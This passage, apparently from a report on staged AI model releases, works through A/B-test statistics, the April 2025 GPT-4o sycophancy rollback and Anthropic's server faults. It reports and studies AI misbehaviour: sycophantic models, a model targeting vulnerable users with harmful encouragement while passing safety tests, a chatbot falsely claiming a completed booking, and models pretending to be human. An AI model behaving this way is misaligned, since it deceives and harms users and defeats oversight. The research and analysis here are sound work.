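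Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on safeguards for a wider release. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its plan to introduce them first with a less dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, while approved partners got Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split for the current version.

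This approach suits misuse because the danger depends on who has the model. Vetting keeps it away from most attackers and gives defenders time to repair their software. The risk of sycophancy depends more on what people talk about, and a security team checking a power company's code has little reason to ask the model for advice about a marriage. Anthropic notes that the limited release of Mythos Preview reduced this risk, and it called tests of ordinary conversation "less relevant" for that reason, though it ran them anyway. The limited release did reduce exposure, but it also meant that two months with selected partners could have taught the company very little about how such a model treats someone who is lonely. Fable 5 was also a different model from Mythos Preview, so any reassurance from the partners would have been partly out of date.

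### Volunteers

Volunteers are the first group likely to bring the model their everyday problems, although they tend to be enthusiasts and know that they are testing something. A developer can at least hide which model they are testing. On LMArena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. xAI entered two versions of its Grok 4.1 model under the code names "quasarflux" and "tensor". xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the first of these, which reasons before it answers, led the ranking with 1,483 points, 31 more than the best model from any other company. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance of winning a single vote with that lead is

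$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-31/400}} \approx 54\%$$

A model can therefore reach the top with answers that people like only slightly more often. Visitors usually have little at stake when they vote. For example, someone who enters an invented business plan won't lose any savings by following the advice. Volunteers would be more informative if the developer contacted them again after two weeks and asked whether they had acted on any advice, how it turned out, and whether they would want the same answer again.

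### A random sample of users

In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. Choosing users at random removes the bias towards enthusiasts. Fault rates vary from week to week even under one model, but testing both versions in the same week cancels most of that variation.

The number of replies that each group needs depends on the two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that the developer wants to distinguish:

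$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. The rates below for emotional reliance and harassment are those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in real use, but the rates for sycophancy are invented.

| Change to detect | Graded replies needed in each group |
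|---|---|
| Sycophancy, from 8% to 12% | 880 |
| Emotional reliance, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 | 92,000 |
| Harassment, from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 | 1.7 million |

Harassment was the more common of the two real faults, but its rise was much smaller, so detecting it takes about 18 times as many replies. A chatbot with a billion exchanges a day would supply the 1.7 million replies needed from a 1% group in about four hours. Grading the replies is harder than collecting them. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, this adds 10 per 100,000 to both rates, and detecting the rise in emotional reliance takes more than 130,000 replies instead of 92,000.

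The formula also treats every reply as independent, although replies to the same person tend to be alike. With $m$ replies per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the developer has to multiply the sample by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 20 replies per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs 267,000 replies instead of 92,000, from about 13,000 people. The developer can grade fewer replies in total by sampling more people and taking only a few replies from each.

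### Why an A/B test can favour the worse version

Developers may be tempted to judge an A/B test by users' reactions, because they can collect these without paying graders. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta using one such reaction, the heart emoji, which users of the company's chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its replies. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used the prediction as a reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

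| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | 28% more | Lower still |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for both versions trained on hearts. The most visible change for users was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When the team trained the model too hard to earn hearts, it learned to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" A company that chose between the three versions by hearts alone would have launched the least helpful one.

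Han and colleagues recommend combining the prediction with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But their predictions of popularity had a 0.95 correlation with the actual hearts across ten earlier models. OpenAI's replays did not forecast emotional reliance this well. Popularity is also easier to measure during a trial. Detecting a 28% rise in hearts takes about 230,000 replies in each group, and users mark the replies themselves. Detecting the same percentage rise in emotional reliance, from 12.6 per 100,000, takes about 1.8 million, and someone has to grade them all.

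The trial of Grok 4.1 measured preference too. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI sent preliminary versions to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of them against the one already in use. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the day of the launch, gives the results of two tests of character:

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.1 without reasoning |
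|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty rate | 43% | 49% | 46% |

In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For instance, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and guesses nitrogen instead of hydrogen. xAI states in the model card that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked. The training may have reduced sycophancy compared with an earlier stage, but the finished model was about three times as sycophantic as Grok 4.

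This doesn't prove that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it was sycophantic. The trial used preliminary versions, the model it replaced may not have been Grok 4 itself, and the sycophancy test measures how often a model agrees with false statements, not how much it praises people. Still, xAI released a model with a sycophancy rate of 23%, so any limit it had set must have been higher. Gizmodo tried the model after launch and found it very eager to please.

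One of xAI's examples suggests how a preferred answer can be less honest. A user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The previous model offered sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 wrote a longer and warmer reply, which included "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." The model had no way of knowing that. Many people would find the reply kinder, and it seems harmless here. But assuming the best of the user in the same way could do real harm if they were describing a fight with their child.

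Evidence from other real conversations supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent personal messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me". People who give feedback may not be typical, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely see what happened next. But an A/B test that records approval also misses what happens next, because it measures how people feel about a reply before they have lived with the result.

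Return visits take longer to collect but aren't necessarily a better measure. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But people who have come to depend on a chatbot also return every day, so a rise in return visits can mean that the product has become more useful or that more people can't do without it. A two-week trial will usually end before anyone can tell which. The developer would have to follow both groups for months and ask about things outside the chat, such as whether people see their friends less.

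### The users whom an average hides

Even a good measure can mislead a developer who looks only at the average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

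The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use details about each person to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable 2% and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Ordinary safety training, even when it made up 75% of the data, did little to change the behaviour but improved test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. In another setting, a chatbot that could not complete a booking learned to lie that it had. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of booking.

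These experiments used no real people, and in most of them the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible. The experiments also trained models on approval, which puts far more pressure on a model than a single A/B test does. But a company applies some of the same pressure if it launches whichever candidate users like best with every update. The later studies at Meta and Anthropic support parts of the argument with evidence from real users, though neither shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

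An invented example shows how an A/B test could miss such a change. Each figure is the share of replies that are harmful, assuming everyone uses the chatbot equally often.

| Users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Most people (98%) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Vulnerable people (2%) | 1.0% | 20% |
| Everyone | 1.0% | 0.89% |

The average improves even though vulnerable people receive twenty times as many harmful replies. A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance to report results separately for people in distress, but this needs a larger trial. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 8% to 12% takes 880 such conversations in each group, so a developer would have to screen about 264,000 per group to find them. A large company can afford this, but it involves sorting people by how vulnerable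 they seem, and users may reasonably object.

### Widening the release, and when to stop

If the random sample goes well, the developer can expand to perhaps 10% of users, then half, then everyone. Each step can reveal rarer faults and problems that appear only when the servers are busy. It also shrinks the comparison group still using the old version, which disappears once everyone has the new one. Keeping a random 1% on the old version for a few months would preserve the comparison for slow effects such as dependence. Those people would miss any improvements, so the developer should tell them and let them switch.

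The rules for proceeding are best written before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on an update will find reasons to excuse a bad result. A common mistake is to proceed whenever the test finds no statistically significant rise in harm. Almost any model would pass a small trial under that rule. With 20,000 replies in each group, a test would usually fail to detect even the rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. A stricter rule is to proceed only if the data rule out a rise larger than the developer is willing to accept. To rule out a 50% rise from 12.6 per 100,000, with an 80% chance of passing a model that hasn't changed, the trial needs about 500,000 graded replies in each group.

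Checking the results repeatedly also causes errors. If a team checks ten times during a trial and reacts to the first result beyond the usual 5% threshold, it will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. This is tolerable when the team is watching for harm, since a false alarm only delays the release. But it is a bad idea to end a trial early because the model seems to be succeeding, since the result may be luck and slower harms may not have had time to appear.

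For an update that changes a chatbot's personality, a plan might look like this:

| Audience | What to measure | Stop if | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Blind comparison with the old version | Eight of ten testers think the new one is worse | 1 week |
| Invited testers | Expert review of replies on sensitive subjects | Experts agree that a reply was dangerous | 2 weeks |
| Volunteers | Whether they regret acting on advice | Regret is more common than with the old version | 4 weeks |
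| Random 1% | Graded faults, overall and for people in distress | The data cannot rule out a 50% rise | 4 weeks |
| 10%, then 50% | The same, plus rarer faults | The data cannot rule out a 50% rise | 1 week each |

With these illustrative numbers, running the stages one after another would take about three months, which few companies would accept for every update. Some stages could overlap, and a simple bug fix could skip most of them. The random sample is the hardest stage to do without, because it is the only early one that includes ordinary people in roughly the right proportions.

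The team also has to decide beforehand what it will do if users like the new version but other evidence is worrying. This happened in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B test but some of the company's own testers had doubts about it.

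## Deciding whether to launch: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Seven months later, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's agree on most events, but differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had identified the problem before launch.

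### What went into the update

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

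Adding a signal reduces the primary signal's share of the total score, even if the primary signal itself doesn't change. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably also worked against the primary one. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so their ratings would have pushed the model towards agreeing with users, which the primary signal discouraged.

It is unclear how new this use of feedback was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the first time, after collecting them for years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's explanation of 29 April, describes learning from these ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models. Perhaps OpenAI had used them before in a weaker or less direct way.

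### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The A/B test favoured HH. Only hands-on testing by experts raised concerns.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the process. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block launches.

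OpenAI's strictest launch rules, which come from its Preparedness Framework for capabilities that could cause severe harm, did not cover this kind of fault either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the GPT-4o update, lists the criteria for tracking a capability. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that gradually flatters people into bad decisions does not fit those criteria well. The same revision also moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the Model Spec and to investigations of misuse.

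OpenAI therefore had to weigh users' approval against experts' doubts. It says it considered withholding the update because of those subjective doubts alone, but launched because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have delayed the launch by a few days and written a test for whatever concerned the experts. Neither account explains why the update had to go out that week.

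| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout, and Altman announces the update |
| Sunday 27 April | Late at night, OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | It begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | It publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes a longer account, with promises |

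Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* quotes Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery).

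### Where the two accounts differ

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | The model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style | It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language |
| Whether they named sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | The testers' team set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
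| What counted in favour of launch | Users who tried the model liked it | Users liked it and returned more often |
| The cause | Several changes that may have combined | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |

The disagreement about sycophancy matters most. If members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, felt only a vague unease, OpenAI made an understandable mistake based on weak evidence. If they had identified the problem as sycophancy and were discussing it in a dedicated channel, OpenAI launched despite a specific warning about behaviour that its own published standard discouraged.

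Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", which might mean only that it was not on the testers' list or in their formal report. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a team can discuss something at length on Slack without recording it in a launch review.

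The newspaper's account of what the testers knew seems more likely to be right than OpenAI's. Three employees described the channel, a specific detail that the company could easily have disproved. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback and had an obvious interest in making the warning sound vague. But the employees spoke months later, and knowing how the launch had turned out may have made the warning seem clearer than it was.

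The accounts also differ in how much they emphasize return visits. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures, but explains the launch by saying that users liked the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH also brought people back daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. People may also return for other reasons.

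OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and the newspaper's simpler explanation may reflect what teams found later. The two explanations are compatible if the thumbs signal caused most of the problem and the other changes made it worse.

### Whether a single change would have stopped the launch

A test for sycophancy would have been the easiest to add. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. The test could have been small because HH's flattery was so obvious. Suppose the old version gave sycophantic answers to 10% of test prompts and HH to 30%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, about 60 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

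But a poor sycophancy score would also have had to block the launch. OpenAI was not using its existing tests of hallucination and deception to block launches directly, so it might have launched anyway. The score would have needed a fixed limit, because the version that HH replaced, known as GG, was itself too flattering, and comparing the two would have made HH look better than it was.

Whether a veto for expert testers would have worked depends on whose account is right. People who had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy would probably have used a veto, but people who felt that the tone was slightly off might not have, especially if it meant cancelling months of colleagues' work. Unlike a test, a veto can stop a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

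A longer trial would probably have strengthened the case for launching, because more data would have shown more precisely that users preferred HH and came back to it. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests that people eventually tire of flattery. Some certainly do, but the complaints after launch came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither account shows that the average user disliked HH. The A/B test may have accurately measured what people liked. A longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had also read the conversations or asked people what they disliked.

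Dropping return visits from the measure of success would not have changed the result, since users also preferred HH's answers. OpenAI would have had to count sycophantic replies in the trial itself. That required a way to recognise them, which is most of the work of building a sycophancy test.

The change most likely to have stopped the launch is a sycophancy test with a fixed limit that blocks release if the model exceeds it. A veto would have been the next best change, though it would be more useful against the next unfamiliar fault.

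### What it would cost to let testers block a release

The obvious objection to a veto is that testers will sometimes be wrong. If each of $n$ testers independently objects to a good update with probability $f$, the chance that at least one objects is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If ten testers each object to 5% of good updates, a rule that lets any one of them block a release would stop 40% of good updates. Requiring more objections blocks fewer good updates but lets more bad ones through. The table assumes each tester has a 40% chance of objecting to a bad update.

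| Objections needed, out of ten testers | Good updates blocked | Bad updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 99% |
| Two | 9% | 95% |
| Three | 1% | 83% |

Suppose that one update in ten is bad. Out of 100 updates, the one-objection rule would block about 36 good ones and nearly all ten bad ones, so almost four in five of its alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If an objection only delays the launch for a week while the team investigates, the rule is better than having no veto as long as a bad launch does more than about four times as much damage as a needless week's delay. OpenAI was releasing about five major updates a year, so it would have lost roughly two weeks a year to false alarms.

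Requiring two objections is better still. Per 100 updates, it causes 28 fewer false alarms than the one-objection rule and lets through, on average, less than half an additional bad update. The one-objection rule is worth using only if a bad launch is at least 70 times as harmful as a needless delay. That could be true of an update that puts lives at risk, but probably not of one that makes the model overuse emoji.

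These figures are invented, and real testers are less independent than those in the formula. They talk to each other, and ten people with the same job and similar tastes may all miss the same fault. The rule would also change how people behave. Managers who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore objections or choose more agreeable testers, and testers may keep quiet to avoid being the one who delayed a launch. A short delay that triggers a specific test is easier to accept than a power to cancel, and does much less harm when the testers are wrong.

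If OpenAI had applied the two-objection rule in April 2025, it would almost certainly have delayed HH, since "some" of its expert testers had doubts. The delay would have lasted a few days and given the company time to run 60 prompts.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It planned to sometimes let users volunteer to test a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase. Its public record since then is mixed.

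| Promise | Record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour block a launch | Kept in at least one case, but a worse test result doesn't always stop a release |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Results published for GPT-5, but not for two later default models |
| Offer an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | No sign of one in the model release notes up to August 2026 |
| Announce subtle changes | Mostly kept, with some late notices |
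| Explain known limitations | Kept for some updates, but not for recent changes in tone |

OpenAI started well on sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the promises, reports an offline test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. The company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, which it had not done in the trial of HH. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying ones.

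However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the grader behind that score missed subtle flattery, training could have made the model's flattery subtler but not much rarer, and a test with the same grader would not show this. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises a similar worry that models will learn to flatter people in ways they don't notice. Some of the improvement was real, since Kirgis and colleagues, using their own grading, also found much less harmful behaviour in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. But a developer needs at least one test of sycophancy that it doesn't also use for training.

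Later reports give outsiders less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but gives no result for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, gives none either. OpenAI may well have run such tests and not published the results. But these are the models people use for everyday conversation, and outsiders have to find out independently whether they have become more flattering.

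The August card also describes a launch decision rather like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's safety policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% with the previous default model. Failures became three times as common. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies during online trials.

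This was a better reason than OpenAI had for launching HH, because the trials looked for harmful replies and did not just measure approval. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than GPT-5.5 Instant had at its launch in May. But the card doesn't give the size of the trials, so readers can't tell whether the trials could have detected a rise in harmful replies. For example, if harmful replies about self-harm had risen from 10 to 30 per 100,000, OpenAI would have needed to grade about 78,000 replies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

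OpenAI wrote in the August card that it would investigate why its offline and online results disagreed. It had written the same thing in May about GPT-5.5 Instant. Until it has an explanation, it can't know which result to believe, and both times it relied on the more reassuring one to release the model.

Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* describes another mixed result. On a sample resembling real traffic, GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often than its predecessor, but it was much less likely to invent the results of tools. OpenAI suspected that some of the increases were false positives and planned to look into them. The company evidently weighs such results against each other. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of how the model reported its work to users, so a fault in behaviour can now stop a launch. It is still unknown whether sycophancy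 alone would be enough.

The promise to announce subtle changes is the easiest to check. In August 2024, OpenAI half-jokingly described one GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. By 2026, it was announcing much smaller changes. In January it announced a system prompt edit that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in March it said GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…".

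Some notices came late. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, the one for the most thorough answers. The release notes list all this under 4 February, when the company corrected the mistake, so for 25 days users who thought the model had become worse could not confirm it there. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an update for users in distress on the day it went out, but published the safety results 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

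OpenAI has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. In a June 2025 notice about ChatGPT's voice mode, it warned of sounds resembling advertisements and odd changes in pitch. But it mentioned no drawbacks in any of its five notices about tone or style between January and May 2026, even though a warning in April 2025 would have been most useful for this kind of update.

As for the alpha phase, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch that began with a limited set of organisations and reached paying users over the following days. Such a gradual rollout leaves little time for early users' feedback to change the model. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only in "some cases", so it hasn't strictly broken its promise.

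The company also said in April 2025 that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. The incentive that favoured HH was still there six months later, though this doesn't prove that anyone loosened a launch test.

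### Launch rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI's current rules are stricter, at least for its most capable models. According to its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI holds safety reviews before staff use a model and again before release, and at each stage it evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that could block even internal use, then restricted access for a period before most staff could use the model as a coding agent.

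The company's leaders still make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November post says only that the group "may" review decisions about whether a model is ready for the next stage. OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" that the company is still working towards.

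Most of these rules respond to agents that break into other systems, and they may do little about an update to a chatbot's personality. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers catastrophic and systemic risks as defined by American and European law. Under OpenAI's promises, a version like HH should now be tested for sycophancy when it is reviewed, and testers' doubts should formally count in the decision. But the company has not published a sycophancy score that would stop a release, so its leaders would again have to weigh those doubts against a successful trial.

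Anthropic also relies heavily on judgement. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Two months later, the company still withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills. A company can be cautious without a fixed rule, but outsiders then can't know in advance what would make it stop.

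## Noticing a regression after launch

Some bad updates will reach users however strict the launch rules are. The harm they do depends partly on the time to detection, which is how long the developer takes to recognise a regression after it reaches users. Developers can learn of a regression from complaints, their own staff, graded samples of conversations, usage statistics, or outsiders who track the product. In most cases that companies have written about, users complained first, and the company often took weeks to work out why.

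### Why complaints are hard to interpret

Complaints take little effort to collect and come from all kinds of users, but people complain whether or not anything is wrong. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collected two days of complaints from the forum Hacker News after Anthropic and Google released new models in September 2026. Paying users called a new Claude model "absolutely horrendous" and said an Opus model had got worse, while other users defended the releases.

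Many complaints also give engineers little to work with. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user writes that the model used to run for hours at a very high reasoning setting and now "does not seem as capable", and others had the same impression. The cause could be shorter reasoning time, harder tasks or bad luck, and engineers can't reproduce the problem from an impression alone.

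People's standards also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions never changed. Visitors can vote that both answers are bad, and for the same pair of models the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. But in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning about as often as before. A developer who tracks only users' ratings could therefore conclude that an unchanged chatbot had got worse.

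Comparison with an unchanged model can correct for this drift. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's results for the trend in other unchanged models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer could do the same with an old version. If dissatisfaction rises by 5 points for the new version and 2 points for the old one, about 3 points remain unexplained. The drift may be larger or smaller among paying customers, who know which product they are using.

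Complaints are least useful for catching faults that people enjoy or never see. Someone whose chatbot has begun to agree with everything may like the change. When software calls a model automatically, nobody may be reading the answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who warns that in such pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

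### What the developer can see for itself

Staff can describe a fault precisely, but only if they use the same product as customers. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team had seen no immediate sign of this in its own use or in its main product statistics. OpenAI moved all its employees to the customers' setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a product on or off for particular users.

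A small group of engineers then spent a week working only on finding causes. They found several small problems but no single large one. One bug, which made replies switch language mid-sentence, affected less than 0.25% of sessions, too few to change an average much. But usage statistics did help the team locate one problem. The team modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version and other factors, and the results gave some support to tests in which older machines performed slightly worse. OpenAI stopped using those machines.

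The search still missed a fault in a security measure that ran before the main program started. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, says the fault shipped on 1 October. The developer reported it 99 days later, on 8 January 2026, with a cause, benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and the fix came the next day.

Usage statistics can make a sycophantic model look like an improvement, since people returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Grading a random sample of replies avoids this problem. OpenAI used this method to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and found the rise in emotional reliance it had failed to predict. However, graders only look for what their instructions describe, and privacy rules limit which conversations a developer may read.

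A gradual change can also escape a graded sample if the developer chooses the wrong comparison. Suppose that 8% of replies are sycophantic, that the share rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, and that the developer grades 5,000 replies a week. To stand out from chance, the difference between two weeks has to exceed about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points. A developer who compares each week with the one before will almost never see a difference that large. One who compares each week with the first should see it after about six weeks.

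### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 report on its server faults shows how several problems can obscure one another. On 5 August, the company's systems began misrouting a small share of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Even if people complain three times as often about a misrouted request as about a normal one, a fault in 0.8% of requests raises total complaints by only 1.6%.

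Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares code for Google's chips, so the system sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sharply increased the misrouting. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

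About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages then tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a persistently worse product while others saw nothing wrong, so their contradictory reports looked random.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company's early notices each described only some of the faults. One that Willison quotes reported 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 and the same problem in Opus 4.0. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems.

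### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic again took weeks to explain a decline that users had noticed. This time the faults were in the Claude Code program, so tests of the models and servers could not reveal them.

| Change | Reached users | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
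| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

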